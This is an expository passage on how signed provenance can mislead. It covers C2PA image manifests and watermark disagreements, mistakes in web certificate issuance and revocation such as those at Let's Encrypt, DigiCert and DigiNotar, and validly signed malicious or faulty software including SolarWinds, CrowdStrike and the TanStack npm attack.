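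Average error rates are even less useful for false camera labels, because some people produce those labels deliberately. Someone who wants readers to believe in an invented flood will look for a camera that signs images it didn't take, as the Nikon did. A camera model could therefore have a tiny error rate across millions of honest photographs and still put a false label on the flood picture.

### When the record and the watermark disagree

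The editor could look for a second signal, such as a watermark, which is a pattern that software hides in an image's pixels and that a matching detector can find later. Unlike a manifest, a watermark can survive a screenshot. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that OpenAI began adding Google's watermark, SynthID, to its images in May 2026. It also describes how the watermark exposed a fabricated image of the US senator Mitch McConnell even though people had taken screenshots of it and shared it on several platforms.

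The signed manifest and the watermark come from separate processes, so they can disagree. In March 2026, Nemecek, He and colleagues produced such disagreements on purpose in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL and hid a 256-bit watermark in each with Pixel Seal, a tool from Meta. They then signed the images with two different manifests. The accurate manifest used the action `c2pa.created` and the digital source type `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, and named the model. The misleading one listed only a `c2pa.edited` action by "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the digital source type.

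All 500 misleading manifests passed the signature check. The watermark detector, which needs 75% of the bits to match, recovered 99.9% on average from the same files. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public verification site displayed one image as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest and as human-edited when it carried the misleading one. The site's only warning was about the certificate, which the researchers had issued to themselves. In C2PA's terms, their manifests were valid but not trusted.

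The misleading template also begins with an action that C2PA doesn't accept as the first in a list, so a strict validator might reject it. An attacker could get around this by putting `c2pa.opened` first and declaring a source file of unknown origin.

The manifest and the watermark don't quite contradict each other. If a person opens a generated picture in an editing program, brightens it and exports it, the record of an edit and the watermark would both be correct. The misleading manifest doesn't state that a human made the image, but readers get that impression from what it leaves out and from how the site displays it.

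Nemecek and colleagues propose that a checker read both the manifest and the watermark, and flag any image that has an AI watermark but a valid manifest with no AI disclosure. Their rule sorted all 3,500 test images correctly. Of these, 2,000 had the misleading manifest, including copies that the researchers had compressed, cropped or passed through a simulated screenshot before signing. They also suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to look for a watermark before they issue a manifest. Google's chatbot Gemini already verifies C2PA manifests and checks for SynthID watermarks, according to EBU Spotlight, a site of the European Broadcasting Union.

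The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because every test image came from the same generator and had either a strong watermark or none. The test also included no photographs, so it can't show how often a detector would mistakenly find a watermark in one, which is the error that would hurt the photographer in the flooded street example.

The rule wouldn't catch her false AI label either. Her picture has a valid manifest and no watermark, and the rule classifies all such images as "Authenticated Content", whether or not the manifest lists AI. A stricter rule could flag images that have no watermark but whose manifests list AI, but many generators don't add watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey that found only 38% of image generators had adequate watermarking.

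In the opposite case, the record is right and the watermark detector is wrong. Berg (2026), in *Novel Vulnerability Report*, describes a portrait that he took with a Canon camera and adjusted by hand in Lightroom. The file had a valid Adobe manifest listing the manual edits, but Gemini's response was that the picture contained SynthID and that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of it. Berg blames his use of masks, which let a photographer adjust one part of a picture at a time. That explanation came from his conversation with Gemini about a single picture, so it's weak evidence about the cause. He suggested that Google use the signed record to check the watermark result, but Google's bug reporting program rejected the idea.

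If Berg's account is right, the rule Nemecek and colleagues propose would classify his photograph as an "Authenticated Fake", because his file, like their misleading files, has both a signed record of ordinary editing and a detected AI watermark. A joint check can show that the two signals disagree, but not which one is wrong.

Berg's case isn't the only one. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had identified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Full Fact calls the images "apparently real", and the qualifier is fair because a denial isn't proof and people don't always know which of their tools use AI. No signature was wrong in these cases, but an editor who used the detector to settle a doubt about a signed record could have replaced one error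 with another.

People who reach the detector through a chatbot face one more source of error. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about the same image three times. Gemini first reported that SynthID had found AI manipulation. The second time, it called the image an authentic photograph without running the SynthID check. Less than an hour later, it ran the check and reported that Google's AI had not made the image. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes a similar reversal with a video file.

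An editor can't tell how much a missing watermark should reduce the 89% unless she knows how many generators add one. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the detector finds a watermark in half of the correctly labeled AI images and in 0.5% of the wrongly labeled photographs. The images with no detected watermark would then be 350 AI images and about 90 photographs, so the chance that AI made the picture would drop only to about 80%. If 95% of the labeled AI images had a detectable watermark, the same negative result would lower the chance to 28%.

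The calculation also assumes that the two signals fail independently. Jia and colleagues warn against counting results as independent evidence when they share a training source, an issuer or a weakness. They also treat a conflict between a manifest and a watermark as a separate state, which a reviewer should record instead of averaging the two results. For the flooded street, the best evidence would come from outside the editing program, such as the original file on the photographer's memory card or other people's pictures of the street.

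### Microsoft's combination of three signals

The most detailed attempt to combine these signals comes from Microsoft, which helped found C2PA. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from January, adds a third signal, the fingerprint. This is a short code that software computes from an image's appearance, so that a slightly altered copy gets the same or nearly the same code. The company stores the codes in a database that it can search for matches. Fingerprints can produce false matches, and the report recommends them only for manual investigation.

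Young and colleagues list 60 combinations of results from the three checks, for media that a company generates and signs in its own data center. Only 20 of them give high confidence, and these come down to two situations:

1. The file has a valid manifest, and the hash in the manifest matches the file.
2. The file has lost its manifest, but a watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

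In the report, high confidence means that the signer signed this file and made these statements. The report treats the statements as accurate only when Microsoft is the signer and both generation and signing took place online. This is reasonable, since the company that ran the model knows that it ran. A bug in the service could still write the wrong value, and the reasoning doesn't apply to a program that receives a picture from elsewhere.

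The flooded street would get a high-confidence result because Microsoft's procedure stops as soon as it finds a valid manifest with a matching hash, without checking the watermark. The misleading files of Nemecek and colleagues would also pass if a recognized authority had issued the certificate. The procedure is good at recovering lost records and rejecting altered files, but it doesn't check whether a valid record contradicts the pixels.

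Young and colleagues describe a "reversal attack", in which a correct record makes a real photograph look synthetic. An attacker makes a tiny change to a genuine photograph with a generative fill or erase tool and lets the tool sign an accurate record of the edit. A simple checker then reads the watermark and reports that the image is AI-generated or modified, and the attacker can use this result to dismiss the photograph as fake. The attack requires no stolen key, and the signed file is the same as one from a photographer who has innocently removed a speck of dust.

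Their remedy is to show more of the record, including a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed. Someone who sees that the edit covered a patch of sky can judge that the flood is real. This works only if the tool recorded the region and the platform kept the manifest. The report also advises public checking tools to show only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. Under that rule, Berg would not have been shown an AI result, assuming the checker relied on his valid manifest.

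The report warns that signing on users' own devices will probably produce "non-AI content that is marked as synthetic", as well as AI content without a manifest. The main reason is that the owner of a personal computer can alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. The report gives no rate for such errors.

Its warning about AI detectors also applies to signed labels. The better a detector performs, the more people trust it, and the more damage its remaining mistakes do. In the invented example, cutting the signer's error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the editor's confidence in a label from 89% to 99%. Far fewer photographers would get a false label, but those who did would have a harder time convincing the editor that it was wrong.

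### What readers do with labels

The editor can do this arithmetic, but most readers see a short label next to a picture, and experiments suggest that they draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support. In a study summarized in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images, as intended. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and more skeptical of true claims that came with labeled AI images. They treated a label about a picture's origin as evidence about the truth of the accompanying claim. A reader who sees an AI label on the picture of the flooded street is therefore more likely to doubt that the flood happened.

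Other studies support this. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a probability sample of British adults saw an article labeled as AI-generated and the other half saw it without the label. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had little other effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels on images, describes earlier research in which labels lowered trust even in true headlines because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. Readers who make the same assumption about pictures will take the record of a removed speck as a sign that AI made the photograph.

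*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that comes close to testing a false AI label directly. They showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and presented them as written either by a person or by AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. People scrolling through a social network in 2026 also see a mix of human and AI content.

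Signed records can also raise trust. Jia and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Trattner and others that found C2PA labels increased trust in digital news platforms across Western countries. Whether this is good depends on how often the records are right, because a false camera label would produce the same increase.

Putting a warning on some items also makes people find the others more credible, and according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* this happens even after researchers explain the labeling policy. Some increase is justified. With the invented rates from the first example, the chance that AI made an unlabeled image is about 3%, down from 10%. But this assumes that 70% of AI images have a label. If only 18% did, the chance would still be about 8%, and a reader would learn almost nothing from the missing label.

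## What happened when web certificates were issued in error?

Certificate authorities have to report their mistakes in public, whereas software companies don't have to publish how often their signed AI labels are wrong. Let's Encrypt has described in detail how it signed about three million certificates by mistake, and DigiCert has done the same for 83,267.

A website certificate certifies only that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks the certificate and confirms that the server holds the matching private key. If an authority mistakenly issues a certificate for the bank's domain to a criminal who can also intercept a customer's traffic, the customer's browser will accept the criminal's server as the bank's.

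An authority can't see who owns a domain, so it sets a test that only the person in control of the domain should be able to pass. For example, it may ask the applicant to publish a random value in the domain's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a certificate as an attestation that the issuer has satisfied itself under its own documented procedures. A bug in the software that carries out those procedures can lead the authority to sign a wrong certificate in good faith, much as the editing program's maker signed the record of the flooded street.

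### Let's Encrypt in 2020

Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, issues free certificates that last 90 days. Before it issues one, it has to look for a CAA record, a DNS entry in which a domain's owner can list the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, requires them to make this check no more than eight hours before issuing the certificate.

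Once a customer passed a test showing control of a domain, Let's Encrypt accepted the result for 30 days. A customer who came back after a week didn't have to pass the test again, but the authority's software, Boulder, had to recheck the domain's CAA records. According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), when a request contained several domains that needed rechecking, Boulder checked one of them repeatedly and ignored the rest, so with ten domains it would check one ten times.

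The bug had probably been in the software since July 25, 2019. Let's Encrypt confirmed it at 03:08 UTC on February 29, 2020, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later and had a fix in place by 05:22. Let's Encrypt didn't say in its announcement who first noticed the problem. The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, about 2.6% of those then active. Let's Encrypt (2020) explained to its customers that about a million of these were duplicates, covering the same domains as others on the list, because sites that renewed very often were the most likely to trigger the bug.

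Very few of these certificates could have gone to the wrong person, because the check that the applicant controlled the domain had worked and only the recheck of the owner's permissions had failed. When Let's Encrypt found the bug, 445 of the certificates, about one in 6,850, covered domains whose CAA records prohibited it from issuing. Some of those owners may have obtained the certificate themselves and changed the record later. But the Forum's rules require an authority that skipped the check to revoke the certificate, whether or not it is correct, and Let's Encrypt had five days to do it.

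In *Let's Encrypt*, an entry on Mozilla's public bug tracker, the authority's representative, jaas, asked for an exemption. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, replied that it doesn't grant exceptions and that each authority must decide for itself whether revoking on time would do more harm than breaking the rule. By the deadline on March 5, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, 56% of the total. These were the 445, plus others it believed their owners had replaced or no longer used. It left 1,336,893 unrevoked, and its scans showed about 65% of those were still in use.

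Let's Encrypt defended this decision by arguing that many visitors blocked by their browser would search for a way around the error. The top Google result for Firefox's message explained how to switch off the revocation check. Visitors who did so would probably never switch it back on, and they would learn to ignore other warnings too. This may well be true, but the argument gets stronger as the mistake gets bigger, so an authority could use it to excuse its worst errors. Let's Encrypt conceded that the same argument would apply to any future revocation of millions of certificates, and promised a protocol that would let websites replace theirs automatically.

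Let's Encrypt kept scanning twice a week and revoking certificates as their owners replaced them. The number still outstanding fell to 685,234 by March 27 and 124,940 by May 4. By May 29, the last ones had expired or been revoked.

### DigiCert in 2024

DigiCert's bug was in the test of control itself. One way to pass was to create a DNS entry whose name began with the random value and which pointed to DigiCert:

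```
_randomValue.foo.example.com  CNAME  dcv.digicert.com
```

The Forum's rules require the underscore at the front. For some customers, DigiCert's system supplied a random value without the underscore and then didn't check for it.

The underscore matters because some companies let the public register names under a domain they own. Suppose one of them runs dyn.example. An attacker asks DigiCert for a certificate for dyn.example, receives the random value k7x2, registers k7x2.dyn.example like any other user and points it to DigiCert. The test succeeds, and the attacker gets a certificate for the whole service. Such companies protect themselves by refusing to register names that begin with an underscore, which works only if certificate authorities require the underscore.

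DigiCert (2024) gave a different reason in its public notice, which was the first explanation customers received. It said the danger was that the random value might accidentally match a real name, and that the odds of this were "practically negligible". An outside commenter on the company's incident report pointed out the real danger and accused DigiCert of spreading misinformation.

*DigiCert*, the incident report by Rowley, the company's head of compliance, traces the bug to August 2019, when engineers began to split an old program into separate services. The old program had added the underscore automatically. The engineers carried that step over to some of the new services but missed one. Their tests checked that customers could complete each process, but didn't check the format of the random value. In June 2024, the engineers merged the code that generated the values to simplify the system.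 The new version always added an underscore, which fixed the bug without the engineers knowing it had existed.

The accidental fix also exposed the bug, because outsiders noticed that the values had changed. On June 4, GlobalSign, another authority, emailed a DigiCert employee with a question about this kind of validation. On July 3, a researcher asked whether certificates without the underscore needed to be revoked. Support staff answered that the change was trivial and asked for the serial numbers of faulty certificates. Rowley had staff check sample certificates, but most had been issued after the accidental fix, so they looked fine. A browser maker's representative then helped turn the researcher's complaint into a precise list of questions. On July 27, engineers reviewed the code as it had been before June and found the missing step.

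The bug affected 6,807 customers. DigiCert had to revoke all 83,267 certificates, including some that were sound, because it had not recorded which customers had typed the underscore themselves.

A certificate authority that finds a fault in its test of domain control has only 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates. DigiCert notified its customers on July 29. The next day Alegeus Technologies, which runs payment systems for health benefits, sued for breach of contract and obtained a temporary restraining order that prohibited DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. Alegeus told the court that hundreds of its own clients had to help with the replacement and that its contracts promised them much longer notice. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides for the industry, reports that Alegeus also argued that the error was DigiCert's and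 that a week's delay would do no harm. The slides list two objections, that the court didn't have all the contract documents and that the Forum's rules oblige customers to accept immediate revocation. The contract was less clear. According to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a blogger's reading of the court filings, the main agreement described itself as the entire agreement and had no relevant passage on revocation.

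The order covered one customer, but it contributed to a delay for all of them. In *DigiCert*, a second report about the late revocations, Rowley (2024) writes that every certificate missed the 24-hour deadline. DigiCert could have revoked them all in about an hour and a half, but customers had warned it about the effects on health care, telephone networks and other critical services, and it had passed these warnings on to browser makers. Once it allowed exceptions, so many customers applied that its staff couldn't sort the urgent cases from the rest, so it gave everyone up to five days. Some customers had mistaken the warning email for phishing. DigiCert had revoked all 83,267 certificates by August 3, and by August 9 it had also revoked 1,308 email certificates that it had found late. Alegeus's lawyers had told the court on August 1 that the two companies had reached a preliminary agreement,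 according to heise's *DigiCert*.

A reader of the blog asked what danger there was in leaving Alegeus's certificates in place for a few days, since the company's lawsuit had confirmed that it ordered them. The objection seems right for those certificates. But the 24-hour rule has to work for an authority that can't tell its honest customers from an impostor, and DigiCert had no time to ask thousands of customers one by one. A member of Google Chrome's certificate team suggested that authorities could run two or three different tests before issuing a certificate, so that a flaw in one would not cast doubt on the result.

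### An intruder and a careless test

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for domains such as google.com. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's final report, dates the first to July 10. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew of and believed it had contained the damage. But it had missed the one for google.com, which somebody used for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran.

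The investigators listed 531 false certificates but could not complete the list, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. He could also have made certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. Nobody could rely on anything that DigiNotar's compromised systems had signed. CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* records that Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting the company's certificates.

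More recently, between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes Fina's explanation that staff entered the wrong address while testing the system. Fina said that it had kept the private keys to itself and destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this, but found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

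| Case | What went wrong | Certificates | Did they attach a domain or address to the wrong key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt, 2020 | A bug skipped a repeated check | 3,048,289 | Almost never, as far as anyone knows |
| DigiCert, 2024 | A bug weakened the test of control | 83,267 | Possible, but probably rare |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | An intruder issued certificates | 531 known | Yes, all of them |
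| Fina, 2024–2025 | Staff tested with someone else's address | 12 | Yes, all of them |

So the two largest cases produced few or no false statements, but millions of statements that the authority had no right to make. "Issued in error" covers both false and unauthorized statements. The same distinction applies to a buggy editing program, which will sometimes sign a correct AI label by luck.

### The rules for repair

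An authority has 24 hours to revoke a certificate if it learns that its check that the applicant controlled the domain should not be relied on, and five days for some other faults. The rules leave room for dispute about when these periods begin. DigiCert counted from when it had a list of affected certificates, about 20 hours after its first public report, but a critic on the bug tracker thought the 24 hours began when the company learned of the problem.

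The authority must also explain itself in public. In *CA/Responding To An Incident*, Mozilla asks for a first report within 72 hours. In the Let's Encrypt case, it also expected weekly updates and a schedule for the remaining certificates. Mozilla does not accept the excuse that a mistake poses no security risk. The DigiCert reports are frank partly because outsiders could question them on the same page. Rowley blamed himself for the missed warnings and resigned.

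Browser makers enforce the rules by deciding which authorities their software accepts. They don't punish every breach. Chrome's team told DigiCert that a late revocation alone was not reason enough to act. But in June 2024, a month before the DigiCert case, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, a large authority, because of "a pattern of compliance failures", many of them late revocations. Chrome and Mozilla rejected only the certificates that Entrust issued after November 2024, according to Cloudflare, so its existing customers had time to switch to another authority. DigiNotar's customers had no grace period, because nobody could tell which of its older certificates were genuine.

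DigiNotar also led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public, searchable logs whose entries nobody can delete. Many browsers reject a certificate without proof that it is in at least two logs. The logs don't prevent errors, but they let a domain's owner discover a certificate she never ordered. The Fina certificates were found this way, although not quickly. Cloudflare runs such a log and a monitoring service for its customers, but its alerts didn't cover certificates for internet addresses, and its staff misjudged the first two outside reports. One of the twelve certificates stayed valid for 103 days.

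A log wouldn't have revealed the Let's Encrypt or DigiCert bugs on its own. It shows which domain and key a certificate contains, but not how the authority checked them. An owner who looked up her certificate would have recognized it as hers. Public logs for other signed statements would have the same limitation.

The newest rule shortens the life of every certificate. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) proposed cutting the maximum in stages from 398 days to 47, and the time for which an authority may reuse a domain check from 398 days to 10. The vote passed (Helme, *shorter certificates are coming*). The limit on certificate life has been 200 days since March 15, 2026, and will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

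APNIC doubts that shorter lifetimes will stop attackers, who now need minutes rather than months to exploit a stolen key. That is a fair criticism, but shorter lifetimes help a lot with honest mistakes. Under the 2029 rules, an authority could reuse a flawed check for at most 10 days, and the resulting certificate would last at most 47. Every certificate affected by a bug would therefore expire within 57 days of the bug's repair, even if nobody ever noticed the bug. Under the old limits, this could have taken 796 days. DigiCert accidentally fixed its bug in early June 2024, so under the 2029 rules its last faulty certificate would have expired by early August, about when the company finished revoking them.

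### Why browsers stopped asking about revocation

Revocation works only if news of it reaches the browser. Many browsers used to ask the authority about each certificate through OCSP. APNIC explains that this failed because every query delays the page and reveals to the authority which site someone is visiting and when. The authority also has to answer very quickly at all times, and Let's Encrypt was receiving about 340 billion queries a month at the start of 2025.

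The worst problem with checking whether a certificate has been revoked is that most software connects even if the authority doesn't answer, because refusing would make every website depend on the authority's servers. An attacker has to intercept someone's traffic to use a false certificate, so he can also block the query, and the check fails in the situation it was designed for. The check can also fail when the authority answers, because "good" only means that the authority has not revoked a certificate with that number. In 2011 DigiNotar could not revoke certificates that it didn't know existed, and in September it had to change its answering system so that unknown certificates would no longer pass.

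Chrome stopped making these queries in 2012. The CA/Browser Forum voted in 2023 to make them optional for authorities, according to the technical blog Broken by Design. A certificate that Let's Encrypt issued in April 2026 lists only the address of a downloadable revocation list. Browser makers now collect the authorities' lists themselves and send a compact version to every browser. Google's version, CRLSets, leaves out revocations that the company considers unimportant. APNIC ran a tool that reads the list and found only 1,081 entries. Mozilla's version, CRLite, uses a mathematical filter to compress 6.7 gigabytes of certificate data into 1.3 megabytes.

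With this approach, the browser makes no query that an attacker could block, and the authority learns nothing about the visitor. But the lists are always somewhat out of date. Let's Encrypt published one in April 2026 that was valid for nine days, and a browser relying on it could accept a certificate revoked during that time. C2PA still recommends OCSP for signed media.

### Where the comparison breaks down

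A website certificate makes a claim about the present, so an authority can test it again. When DigiCert found its bug, it asked its customers to pass a correct test and issued new certificates to those who did. It didn't have to work out who had controlled each domain a year earlier. The software company behind the flooded street's record can't repair its mistake that way. It can fix the program and export the picture again, but the new export won't show whether a camera or a model made the original. The company needs evidence from the time to establish that, and for most pictures it will have none.

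Old web certificates are also easier to get rid of than signed picture records. A website sends its current certificate with every new connection, so visitors stop receiving the old one once the owner installs a replacement. A picture's record stays with every copy that preserves it, and the company that signed the record may not know where those copies are. When a website's certificate expires, the owner needs a new one, and the authority eventually has to test the domain again. Short certificate lifetimes wouldn't have the same effect for pictures, because a trusted timestamp keeps a record valid after its certificate expires, and nobody has to check again how the picture was made.

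## What happened when faulty or malicious software was validly signed?

Signed software is more like the picture of the flooded street than a website certificate is, because the signature stays with every copy and the publisher can't recall them.

### What a code signature asserts

A code signature is a claim that a particular publisher released exactly these bytes. *The SolarWinds Orion Attack and PKI*, an article by Sectigo, an authority that sells code-signing certificates, says a signature gives no assurance that the code is well written, free of bugs or "benevolent in its behavior".

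When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows displays the publisher's name if the signature is valid and warns of an unknown publisher if it isn't. Many people will take a familiar name to mean that the program is safe, although a valid signature doesn't show that.

Antivirus products have made a similar mistake. In *Certified Malware*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017) copied signatures from other software onto five ransomware files that nearly every product on the scanning service VirusTotal had detected. The signatures didn't match the files, so any proper check would have rejected them, but 34 products missed at least one file they had caught without the signature. The researchers think the products save time by checking signed files less thoroughly.

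An ordinary code signature contains no claim about what the program does, so it has no counterpart to the digital source type in a C2PA manifest. The signature is therefore usually still accurate when a signed program turns out to be harmful.

### SolarWinds: a change before signing

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. According to *SolarWinds' News Timeline* (2021), intruders tested between September and November 2019 whether they could insert code into Orion as the company built it. They later used this access to add a backdoor, now called SUNBURST, which they removed from the build environment in June 2020.

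Microsoft found almost 4,000 lines of malicious code in the affected file and concluded that the intruders had probably inserted them before the final stages of the build, which include signing. SolarWinds' own process then signed the file with the company's real key. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, which made the attack public in December 2020, dates the signatures on the altered updates to between March and May of that year.

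A signature reveals changes made after signing, but the backdoor was added before. Customers who checked the signature would have correctly learned that the update came from SolarWinds. At least two customers had contacted support about problems that may have come from the backdoor, but SolarWinds didn't make the connection at the time.

Kim and colleagues had already found the same thing on a smaller scale. Malware called Induc infected software developers' computers and copied itself into the programs they compiled, and some developers then signed those programs. The researchers found Induc on 93,016 machines, only 180 of which belonged to developers.

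### CrowdStrike: a faulty file from the real source

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers around the world, with no intruder involved. Part of its product, Falcon, runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike has Microsoft certify each new release of Falcon for Windows after extensive tests. The update that caused the crashes was a channel file, not a new release. The file held patterns for recognizing attacks, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classifies it as configuration data.

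| Part | What stood behind it | Its role in the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The Falcon release | Microsoft's certification, after tests with the channel files current at the time | Contained an unnoticed bug |
| The new channel file | A connection restricted to CrowdStrike's servers, a SHA-256 hash and the company's own validator | Triggered the bug |

Falcon's code supplied 20 values to compare with the patterns in this type of channel file, but the file that defined the format specified 21. Nobody noticed, because every earlier pattern, including those in the tests, accepted anything in the 21st position. One of the new patterns required a particular value there. When Falcon tried to read the missing 21st value, it read the wrong part of memory and crashed Windows.

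CrowdStrike's validator approved the channel file because it relied on the same wrong definition. C2PA validators also check files only against rules, so they have a similar weakness.

According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), Falcon accepts channel files only from a server with the expected certificate, and compares each file's hash with one from the same source. The company mentions no separate signature, so strictly speaking the faulty file was authenticated but not signed. A signature would have made no difference, because CrowdStrike did send the file and nobody altered it on the way.

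CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by July 29. The company fixed the mismatch, added a check that prevents such memory errors, began testing every field with specific values and started releasing channel files in stages. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the files.

### How build provenance works

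SolarWinds' customers could check who had released Orion but not how the company had built it. Build provenance is an attestation, a signed statement, about how a piece of software was made. Three open-source projects supply most of the machinery. The in-toto project defines a format for statements about software, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a provenance record should contain and grades the systems that produce it, and Sigstore provides the signing. For a package on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code, the process works roughly like this:

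1. A developer starts a release on a build platform such as GitHub Actions, which fetches the source code and runs the project's build instructions, called a workflow.
2. The platform gives the job a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. The signing software generates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority along with the token. The authority issues a certificate that names the workflow and lasts about ten minutes.
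4. The software puts the hash of the finished package into a provenance record, signs the record and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, which lets anyone confirm later that the certificate was valid at the time.
6. A user's software compares the package with the hash, checks the signature and the log, and should also check that the repository and workflow are the expected ones.

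A shortened record, with invented names and plain words in place of some identifiers, looks like this:

```
"subject": [ { "name": "example-package 2.1.0",
               "digest": { "sha512": "9c1f..." } } ],
"predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
"predicate": {
  "buildDefinition": { "externalParameters": { "workflow": {
      "repository": "example/project",
      "path": "release.yml",
      "ref": "refs/heads/main" } } },
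  "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": "GitHub-hosted machine" } }
}
```

The record is much like a C2PA manifest, because it contains specific statements about how someone produced a file and ties them to the file's hash. It doesn't cover whether the package is safe to install.

SLSA's levels describe how hard it is to interfere with the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and authenticated provenance. Level 3 adds isolation, so builds can't influence one another or access the credentials that sign the provenance. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2.

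### TanStack: accurate provenance for malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the release process of TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript packages. They used the project's identity to publish 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and the campaign spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other publishers. Kurmi (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, reported that people download the affected TanStack packages millions of times a week. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the affected TanStack packages as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance.

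The provenance was also accurate. It named the right repository, workflow and build platform, and SLSA (2026) acknowledges that a check for the expected builder would have passed. By the project's own account of the attack, provenance doesn't establish that the code that ran was the code the developers intended to run, that the source code is benign and free of known vulnerabilities, or that the packages it depends on are sound. It also doesn't cover whether the workflow's settings are safe, and this attack began with an unsafe one.

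Kurmi and others wrote that the packages had Level 3 provenance. SLSA corrected this, arguing that the platform lacked the isolation Level 3 requires, and that this isolation would have blocked the attackers' route. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the argument holds for this attack, which relied on one build contaminating another. Level 3 wouldn't help if a developer deliberately published malicious source code. On GitHub, it also moves trust to whoever controls a shared workflow.

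The best warning sign was the final status of the publishing runs, which was not in the signed record. Both runs that published malicious packages ended in "failure" because the project's own tests had caught a problem, but the packages had already gone out. Standard tools for verifying provenance don't check this status. SLSA also recommends rebuilders, independent parties who build the same source code on their own machines. If a project's builds are reproducible, a difference between a rebuilder's result and the original exposes the contamination.

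Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's blog, argues that the JavaScript community treats provenance as a much stronger defense than it is. The criticism is fair, although provenance does stop an impostor who publishes a lookalike package from another source.

An outside researcher detected the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. The maintainers marked the bad versions as deprecated within the hour, and npm removed the files that evening. Revoking the signing certificates would have achieved little because they had been valid for only minutes, so the repair had to identify the bad versions individually. It came too late for some users, including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the attack reached it on the same day. Outside investigators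 found no tampering in the code it delivers to users.

### Choosing the date from which signatures fail

Publishers of Windows programs usually sign with certificates that last a year or more, so revocation matters more for them. Because a trusted timestamp lets a signature stay valid after its certificate expires, an authority that revokes the certificate must also choose an effective date. Only files signed before that date continue to pass verification.

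Suppose a printer maker receives a certificate on January 10, 2024. It signs and timestamps version 1 of its driver in March 2024, version 2 in February 2025 and version 3 in September 2025. A thief copies the key and uses it to sign malware in October 2024 and June 2025. In December 2025, somebody reports the June malware to the certificate authority.

| Effective date | Drivers that still pass | Malware that still passes |
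|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | None | None |
| October 1, 2024 | Version 1 | The thief's files all fail |
| June 1, 2025 | Versions 1 and 2 | The file from October 2024 |

The authority knows only about the June file, so it may well choose the last date and leave the older malware valid. October 1 would be the best choice, but only the thief knows that, and even that date would make versions 2 and 3 of the driver fail. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) call a revocation hard if it is set to the issue date and soft if it is set to any later date.

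Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, carried a valid signature made with a stolen key. The certificate authority revoked the certificate as of the day the malware was signed, which also invalidated the legitimate programs that the key's owner had signed after that day.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers can find website certificates by scanning the internet, but they have no comparable way to find code-signing certificates. *Issued for Abuse* (2018) notes that there is no official list of legitimate software publishers. The studies therefore start with files that antivirus companies collected.

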